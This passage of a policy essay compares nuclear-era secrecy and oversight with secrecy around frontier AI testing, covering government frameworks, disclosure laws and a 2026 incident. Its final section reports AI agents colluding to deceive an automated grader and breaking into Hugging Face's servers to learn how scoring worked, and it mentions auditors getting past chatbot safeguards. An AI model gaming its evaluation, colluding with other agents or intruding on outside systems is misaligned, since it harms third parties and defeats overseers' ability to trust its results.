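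Two senior officials set out the department's position in a memorandum of 10 March 2026. They told field managers not to give the Board draft rules or internal deliberations, and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. They pointed out that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions and that many buildings at weapons sites are not defence nuclear facilities.

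Both points are true, but they don't justify much of what followed. DNFSB (2026) replied that the next sentence of the law entitles it to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. Congress had settled the question of internal deliberations in 2019. The department's better argument is that officials draft more frankly when outsiders aren't reading, but Congress had already addressed that concern by forbidding the Board to publish the drafts.

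The dispute stopped at least one safety review. Workers at Pantex, who disassemble and reassemble nuclear weapons, check components with electrical testers. A stray current from a tester could be dangerous because the weapons contain explosives. For the review, the Board's staff requested 33 documents and held two meetings with the sites. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had authority to review the testers. The review was still unfinished in July. No known accident has resulted, but any faults the review would have found may remain undetected.

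The public is learning less too. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reported in July that the Board had suspended publication of many of its routine safety reports. In November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) described the Board's continuing trouble getting unredacted reports and databases from the Nevada site. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) said that the White House had not nominated enough members to fill the Board.

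### Reactor rules shared with companies but not the public

In late 2025 the DOE also rewrote safety rules for a group of new experimental reactors without publishing the changes. President Trump had ordered the department to approve at least three such reactors and aim to have them running by 4 July 2026. Private companies were building them, partly in the hope of powering AI data centres. The reactors would normally have needed approval from the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the programme put them under the DOE, which can regulate its own reactors. The Safety Board had no authority over them because it covers only defence facilities.

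Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders for NPR, the American public radio network, and described them in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. The department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It had condensed seven security directives, totalling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. It had also replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactivity into public sewers with guidance that operators should avoid them, and raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an accident investigation.

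The new orders also dropped ALARA, a principle that requires operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", not just below the legal limit. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel that many people in the industry find ALARA too burdensome and that it was worth reconsidering. But she thought the public should have been able to discuss the looser environmental rules. She also asked why the department could share the orders with companies but not with the public.

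Before the Department of Energy (DOE) published its new nuclear safety orders, it shared them with the companies whose reactors it was reviewing. No law required it to ask for public comment, because DOE orders are internal directives, but it had normally posted them in a public database. According to Michigan Public's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department exempted the reactors from an environmental review days after Brumfiel's report, and published the new orders about a month after the report. The environmental review had typically included a public assessment of possible accidents.

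The department withheld the orders without classifying them. It did not claim that they contained military secrets, and their eventual publication suggests that they didn't. The orders may even have been defensible, but nobody outside the department and the industry could dispute them while the department was already using them to review 11 reactor designs.

Similar changes were under way at the weapons sites, where the Board does have a role. Its staff had asked for draft changes to the rules protecting workers from radiation, and for the energy secretary's memo on dropping ALARA. By late April 2026 they had received neither. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) says that Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had already raised its own yearly radiation dose limit for workers from 1 rem to 5,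 the legal maximum. The group campaigns against the laboratory's expansion, but it attributes the figures to an NNSA speech.

In August the department announced that it had revised 46 directives for its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four more, under an initiative called Project Velocity. It described the changes as a move from following procedures to judging results. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 20 November asks the department's inspector general to find out who took part in the changes and whether contractors drafted any of them.

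### What the 1992 Act changed

Pollution regulators gained the power to punish violations, which the Safety Board has never had. In April 1992, a month after Rockwell pleaded guilty, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the federal government for past violations of the hazardous waste law. The case concerned a DOE uranium plant in Ohio. Congress reversed the result that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act.

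The Act let states fine federal plants and let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies, as it would to a private company. It required the EPA to inspect federal hazardous-waste sites every year. It also made the DOE list its mixed waste at each site and submit plans for treating it, which would have forced the department to disclose drums like the ones it had hidden at Rocky Flats. Federal employees, but not their agencies, could still face criminal charges.

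These changes dealt with much of what had gone wrong at Rocky Flats, but they came after the plant had stopped making bomb parts. They also left purely radioactive waste to the DOE, and the president could still exempt a site.

Former workers at the secret Air Force base at Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, sued, saying that the Air Force had burned toxic waste in open pits and made them ill. The EPA then inspected the base. A judge ruled that the EPA's report had to be public unless the president said otherwise, and in 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any disclosure of classified information. Inspectors could therefore check the waste at one of the most secret places in the country, but the workers could not read what they found. Clinton did, however, have to sign the exemption publicly.

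### The naval reactor programme

The US Navy's reactors are the best evidence that a secret programme can be safe without much outside regulation. The Navy has powered submarines and ships with reactors since the 1950s. Many details of the reactors' design remain classified, and the Safety Board has no authority over them. They have run for more than 7,000 years in total. According to the Navy, they have never had a reactor accident or released radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

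Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US naval reactor programme and ran it until 1982, made one office responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. Its director now serves for eight years, longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to that office. Separate boards of examiners regularly test the crews at sea.

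Outsiders have some access to the naval reactor programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new reactor designs, but it can only advise. Congress's auditors, who had spent years criticising the DOE's weapons plants, examined the naval reactor laboratories and told Congress in 1991 that they had found no significant deficiencies. The Navy also depends on ports, including foreign ones, that could turn its ships away after an accident, whereas Hanford's managers needed no such permission from their neighbours.

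The Soviet navy was at least as secretive as the American one and had a far worse safety record. In 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of a submarine near Vladivostok killed ten people. Both navies were secretive, so secrecy can't explain the difference between them. The American record shows that secrecy doesn't always ruin safety, but not that other secret programmes would do as well, because few have had a single office with so much authority over safety, or crews who live so close to the reactor.

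Outsiders can verify the Navy's safety record more easily for large radioactive releases than for smaller failures. The EPA has sampled water and sediment in harbours that nuclear ships use, where a large release would be hard to hide. Smaller failures come to light mainly when the Navy reports them. In 2007 it disclosed that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water for weeks and faked the records. The next year it told Japan that another submarine, the *Houston*, had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactivity, possibly for two years, including on visits to Japanese ports. The Navy deserves credit for these disclosures, but outsiders cannot know how many similar cases it has not disclosed.

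The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought seawater had probably burst in through a failed pipe and the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without the power to drive the boat to the surface. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident because the reactor did not melt or explode. It did, however, later change its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. The Navy began releasing the inquiry's records in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued for them.

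## What governments and companies already keep secret about frontier AI

As of December 2026, no American law makes frontier AI secret the way the 1946 Act made plutonium production secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American developers, sell access to powerful models to almost anyone. But the US government keeps secret how it decides whether a model is dangerous, and the companies keep secret what they know about models they have not released.

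The Atomic Energy Act covers a small part of AI testing. As worded, it would treat a nuclear bomb design as restricted data even if a chatbot produced it, so anyone testing whether a model can reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons may need a security clearance. Anthropic has worked on such tests since 2024 with the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, as it explained in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through a public-private partnership* (2025).

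### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main document on secret AI testing, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, two tasks to complete within 60 days.

The agencies had to set up "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies would use the results to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention tests of whether models help with biological weapons or deceive their developers, so it does not make those tests secret.

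The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consulting other officials. The phrase most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, read it as also letting the director decide when to share results. On either reading, an intelligence agency makes the final decision on which models the government considers powerful enough to review.

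The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order sets this period before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations chosen for early access. News reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release, but the government could get access well before then.

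The order does not classify the framework, and it states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models worldwide, with ninety minutes' notice. According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. One of the models was first restored to a limited group of trusted partners, whom the government did not name, and the department lifted the controls on both on 30 June. The order's statement about licensing did not protect Anthropic, because the department had not relied on the order.

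OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved organisations two weeks before everyone else. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the number of organisations with such access at about 100 and notes that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. So unpublished judgements were already determining who could use a commercial product before the framework existed.

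### CAISI's interrupted reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and used to be the main public source of the government's findings. The order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the new tests.

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work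 with CAISI.

CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models during the pause. It finished the first on 8 July and published its findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. On 23 July it published the second with Britain's AI Security Institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the *Journal*'s sources were right, officials seem to have made an exception for findings about the weaknesses of foreign models, which are the least likely to embarrass an American company or the government that tested its product.

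Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports in a letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Yet the administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to study both and to publish "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department had removed a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Neither the department nor the White House immediately gave a reason.

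CAISI may also have become less independent. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre had begun answering informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

Congress can still test models without relying on CAISI. Its auditors at GAO tested four products already on sale, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and published the results in November. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) describes how investigators got past the products' safeguards. Anyone can examine a commercial chatbot by using it, whereas GAO staff at Savannah River in 1988 had to rely on the plant's records and its employees' accounts.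 But GAO can test a model this way only once it is on sale, and the tests cannot show what the company or the NSA found beforehand.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that its AI framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the public could not read the final version. An unnamed White House official said that just because documents were unclassified did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

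The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would receive the details. The White House did not reply when Semafor, a news site, asked for its reasons. Semafor also heard that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, and that some companies might not join the framework because they knew too little about it.

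Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, but that officials told companies they might add them.

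During a review, which would involve several offices, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That makes sense for judging a product, but it means the government may not see earlier versions that developers use internally.

These rules seem mostly designed to stop a model from leaking, since a stolen copy could give another country or a criminal group the model's abilities. Companies also want to prevent leaks, so the framework protects their commercial secrets as well as the government's. But the rules don't describe any model, and a foreign intelligence service would learn little from knowing that officials keep access logs.

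On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which included groups from the left and right, asked Trump to publish the framework with any sensitive parts removed. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Congress was therefore considering its own AI legislation without having seen the rules the executive branch was already using.

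### The Freedom of Information suit

Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request on 7 August for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued four government agencies on 1 September, and said in its complaint that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The government answered quickly, but the 132 pages it had released by mid-September were heavily redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

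The two sides then reached an agreement, and on 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a small site that tracks AI disputes, gives the fullest account of the letter and its index:

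| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (1), secrecy required by another law (3), privileged internal communications (5) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications (5) |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 | National security (1), secrecy required by another law (3), confidential business information (4) |

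The letter says that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is the administration's most formal reason for the secrecy, but it is hard to reconcile with what an administration official told Axios in August. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records, and the official had treated the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the seven pages may contain some classified details. The letter does not explain the discrepancy, and it says that no part of any record can reasonably be separated and released.

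The claim under Exemption 3 relies on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government and protects what they share. It isn't obvious why that law should cover rules the government wrote. Exemption 5 usually protects drafts and advice, not finished policies, although the presidential communications privilege can cover a final document.

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that the AI companies supplied for national security purposes. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool could also help someone decide whom to attack. But the government could still publish how it chooses the partners.

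Perhaps most revealingly, the only record the government identified about legal authority was a draft executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds, so a judge may still order the release of some of the records.

### What the companies keep to themselves

Commercial confidentiality accounts for most of what outsiders don't know about unreleased models, though it mattered little at the nuclear plants. A company can use a model internally for months before announcing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and nobody outside the company had a right to know about it in the meantime.

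Companies sometimes reveal that they have unreleased models by publishing the models' results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported that month. On 2 December, Anthropic published an internal model's solution to a decades-old problem. Mathematicians could check both companies' proofs, but they could not find out what else the models could do.

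Companies also publish accounts of their models' risks, and they decide how much to include. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks, on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity that OpenAI had let them see. In its complaint, Protect Democracy cites this disclosure as a model for the government. But Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole episode secret.

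Redactions are more common when the subject is a company's own progress. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but it would also apply to evidence of a safety problem that involved the same research methods. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers at least know that the published evidence is weaker than what METR saw.

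### The terms of inside access

METR could write that assessment because Anthropic had given METR's staff inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

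OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's resident inspectors, these evaluators see confidential material and cannot publish all of it. But the Board has a legal right of access, while METR has only an agreement with the company it is examining. The comparison with bank examiners is therefore generous to the evaluators, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may look at.

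Evaluators do not have access to the government's secrets, so an evaluator at OpenAI may study an unreleased model in detail and still not know whether it passes the NSA's threshold. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators also cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The most specific American disclosure law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they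 release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they remove and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nuclear officials had no such duty. Hanford's residents had to find a reference to a missing document before they could request it.

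SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

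The public cannot read these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the details and removes the companies' names, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents occurred and of what kind. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report frankly, but it also prevents customers from using the reports to choose the safer product.

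The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's files or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

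The law protects employees who assess frontier AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Many of the early disclosures about Rocky Flats and Hanford came from people inside the plants, so this protection could be as useful as the formal reports.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models must test them, keep technical documents for the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents to it without undue delay. They must publish a summary of the training data, but most of the safety information goes to officials, who must keep it confidential. Companies that have signed the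 EU's code of practice also send the office reports on each model's risks.

Securities law can bring out information that AI law does not. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and companies that do so must not mislead investors about anything important. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". Investors still did not see the evidence that METR had been unable to publish.

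No general federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or hand over unreleased models. De Mooy mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. For now, members of Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas or ask GAO to test what is on sale, but they have no routine access to most of this information:

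| Information | Public | Congress | Cleared officials | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | What companies, evaluators and GAO publish, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models | The same, plus anything agencies choose to share | The government's classified cyber results | Their own results; the government's only if it shares them |
| Thresholds | Companies' published thresholds, but not the government's | No general access; Democrats were still requesting the framework in October | The classified threshold for covered models | Companies' thresholds; the government's only if it shares them |
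| Incidents | What companies or victims disclose; California's anonymous summary from 2027 | Mostly what is public, unless it uses a subpoena | What companies volunteer; the confidential reports go to California and the EU, not to them | What their agreements with a company cover |
| Internal capabilities | Announcements, research results and redacted reports | Mostly what is public, unless it uses a subpoena | Models that companies submit voluntarily; California separately receives summaries of internal risks | Extensive access for METR at Anthropic; an agreed scope for four groups at OpenAI |

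## Whether classifying frontier AI would weaken its safety

A government that wanted to classify frontier AI would have to choose what to make secret. It could classify a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and are needed to run it. It could also classify training methods, the model's capabilities, research findings about its safety, or incidents in which it went wrong. These decisions are separate and would have different effects.

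| What the government could classify | What secrecy might prevent | What safety work might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival copying the model | Outside study of the model's inner workings |
| Training methods | Rivals catching up faster | Research into how training produces bad behaviour |
| Capabilities | Rivals and criminals learning what is possible | Time for everyone else to prepare |
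| Safety findings | Misuse of weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Checks on the developer's claims |
| Incidents | Copycat attacks | Warnings to victims and lessons for other developers |

Classifying model weights would probably harm safety the least, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep the weights of their best models secret, and outsiders can test those models without the files. The most harm would probably come from classifying information about incidents, since other developers and possible victims need to know what went wrong, while a rival gains little from a general account of it.

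Classification would also take away a company's power to decide what to disclose. A company can publish a trade secret, share it with a customer or let an evaluator publish it. If the information were classified, the company would need the government's permission to do any of these, and an employee who disclosed it without permission could go to prison. Ordinary classification applies to information the government owns or controls, so to cover privately built models, Congress would probably have to pass something like the restricted-data clause of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

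### The case for secrecy

A spy who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run the model, whereas one who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed plutonium. Anyone with unrestricted access to the weights can easily copy them, though the file may be very large. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a scale of five security levels drawn up by researchers at RAND, a policy institute. The highest level is meant to stop the best state espionage agencies, which can assign more than 1,000 people to the job, recruit insiders, and tamper with hardware as well as hack.

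Theft of a model would itself be a safety failure. Developers monitor how customers use their models and can cut off anyone who misuses them, but they can't do either with a stolen copy. The thief could also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Some AI safety findings are dangerous to publish. A report on how testers got a chatbot to help with a biological weapon may tell readers how to do it themselves, whereas a report on leaking sludge at Rocky Flats could not have taught anyone to build a bomb. ACHRE's distinction between the hazard and the means is harder to apply when describing a failure also shows readers how to cause it.

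Published methods can also help rivals. In August 1945 the United States released an official history of the Manhattan Project that left out the most sensitive details. Soviet engineers still used it as a guide to which methods of separating uranium were worth trying. An AI company that explains which training methods worked could save its competitors many expensive failures. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's November assessment.

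Secrecy could give a leading developer more time for safety by protecting its lead. A developer far ahead can delay a model that fails its tests, while one with a rival close behind may feel unable to. If a careful company's methods leak to a careless one, everybody is worse off. This argument depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, when it could instead use it to build something more dangerous sooner.

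Outside evaluators add to the risk of leaks, because spies can target them as well as the companies. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive, but its staff now see some of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

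These are good reasons to guard weights and some training methods, and to hold back the details of weaknesses until someone has fixed them. They don't justify hiding failed safety tests from the public, and they don't require sealing off whole companies. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that most staff do not need direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. Secrecy becomes less effective once a model is on sale, because rivals can train their own models on its answers.

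### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, made the best-known case against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to build more powerful systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

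He thought the most likely result was a system with the wrong goals that this small group believed to be safe. Even if the system did what its makers wanted, they would have enormous power over everyone else.

The prediction of secrecy is well supported. Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually took three to nine months to announce a major new capability. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended, which fits that guess. Companies also build models they never intend to release. The public learned of one in July 2026 because it had helped to break into another company.

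His figure of a few dozen judges is too low for the present system, in which several outside groups examine models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But classification would reduce the number of judges. Background checks for a clearance can take months or years, and by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers. Many of them might never get a clearance.

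A small group can still be right. Kokotajlo mentions the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. A few of them understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk, and they correctly concluded that the test was safe. Nobody can calculate a model's goals from its training, so Kokotajlo expected the equivalent arguments about AI to rely more on speculation. Second and third opinions are more useful when the arguments are speculative.

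His claim that rivals will find out anyway is only partly convincing. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material, and Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb for their first test. But a spy in an AI company might learn that something exists without learning how to build it, whereas the Soviet spies learned both. American companies are also unlikely to spy on each other as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so publishing a method could help a domestic competitor that would not otherwise have learned it.

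Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse, but he changed his mind because he came to believe the rivals were already going as fast as they could. He also argued that a company's explanation of why its system is safe would do little to help anyone catch up. That seems right for most safety arguments, but not for the training details that some of them depend on.

He also predicted that the company would bring in the White House, because a president who had been told of the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. This is a guess about motives, but even a well-meaning official who believed that the project had to stay secret would react in much the same way.

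Even if all these premises are true, it doesn't follow that the system would probably have the wrong goals, because that depends on how hard it is to give an AI system the right ones. Kokotajlo thought rushed developers would make at least a few particularly bad mistakes, in which the system tries to stop people from noticing the mistake. Somebody who expects such mistakes to be rare could accept that secrecy removes useful checks and still think disaster unlikely. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in the argument and was even less confident in any particular policy.

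He proposed a compromise that would keep the weights secret but make much else public. Once a company's models passed an agreed score, it would publish its best internal results and an up-to-date case for why it was not endangering the public. Employees could criticise this case openly without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.

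The last proposal is the riskiest. Some of the 10,000 researchers might misuse a model or collect its answers to train a competing one, and monitoring would not catch all of them. Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He admitted that the same few people would still make the decisions, though with far more people informing and criticising them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

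In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an internal research prototype, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account. It described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police and hired outside specialists.

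OpenAI did not know either. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off two days later. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The activity that led to the break-in had begun in May, and OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

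OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and worked with Hugging Face on its account. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's statement of terms, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

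Even this short visit changed the public account. People had thought one or two agents were involved, but the investigators counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood also found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating. The agents spent most of their effort trying to convince the automated scorer that they had found the answers honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A developer who believed OpenAI's explanation might simply lock up the answers and overlook that the agents had worked together to deceive the system grading them.

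The three investigators looked mainly at one week in July and did not cover most of the period since May. OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this. The investigation was too limited to settle whether that was true.

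Publication also let people fix mistakes. Hugging Face's first detailed account gave the impression that the attackers had hacked Modal, a cloud computing company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had corrected the account to make clear that they had not.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also introduced stricter controls that it said would slow its research, and began monitoring its agents more closely. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell used the incident to argue for federal testing. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, according to midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

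If the law had made such incidents secret, different people would have learned different things:

| Who | What they learned in 2026 | What they would probably have learned if it had been secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | That an AI system had broken in, and within days whose it was | That an AI system had broken in; the rest only if officials agreed |
| The public | The break-in on 16 July and OpenAI's role on 21 July | An attack by an unknown AI system |
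| Congress | What the public knew, plus what its own inquiries found | A private briefing for some members |
| METR and Redwood | What they saw in six days at OpenAI | Nothing, unless they had clearances and an invitation |
| Other AI developers | The published reports | What the government chose to pass on |

Classification would probably not have hidden the break-in, because Hugging Face had its own records and no reason to think they contained an American secret. But secrecy could have hidden OpenAI's part in it, as Macmillan hid the details of the Windscale fire after the milk ban had made the accident impossible to deny. People might then have blamed a criminal group or a foreign government.

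Hugging Face published its notice three days before OpenAI's internal alarm. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim could have raised the alarm, and OpenAI could have decided for itself whether to tell anyone.

The case also shows how restricting access to powerful models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, but a defender needs some capable model.

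In a comment that OpenAI published with its announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the broader conclusion that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Hugging Face's business depends on open AI, so his view is unsurprising. But in this case an outside company reported the break-in first, and outside investigators corrected the explanation for it.

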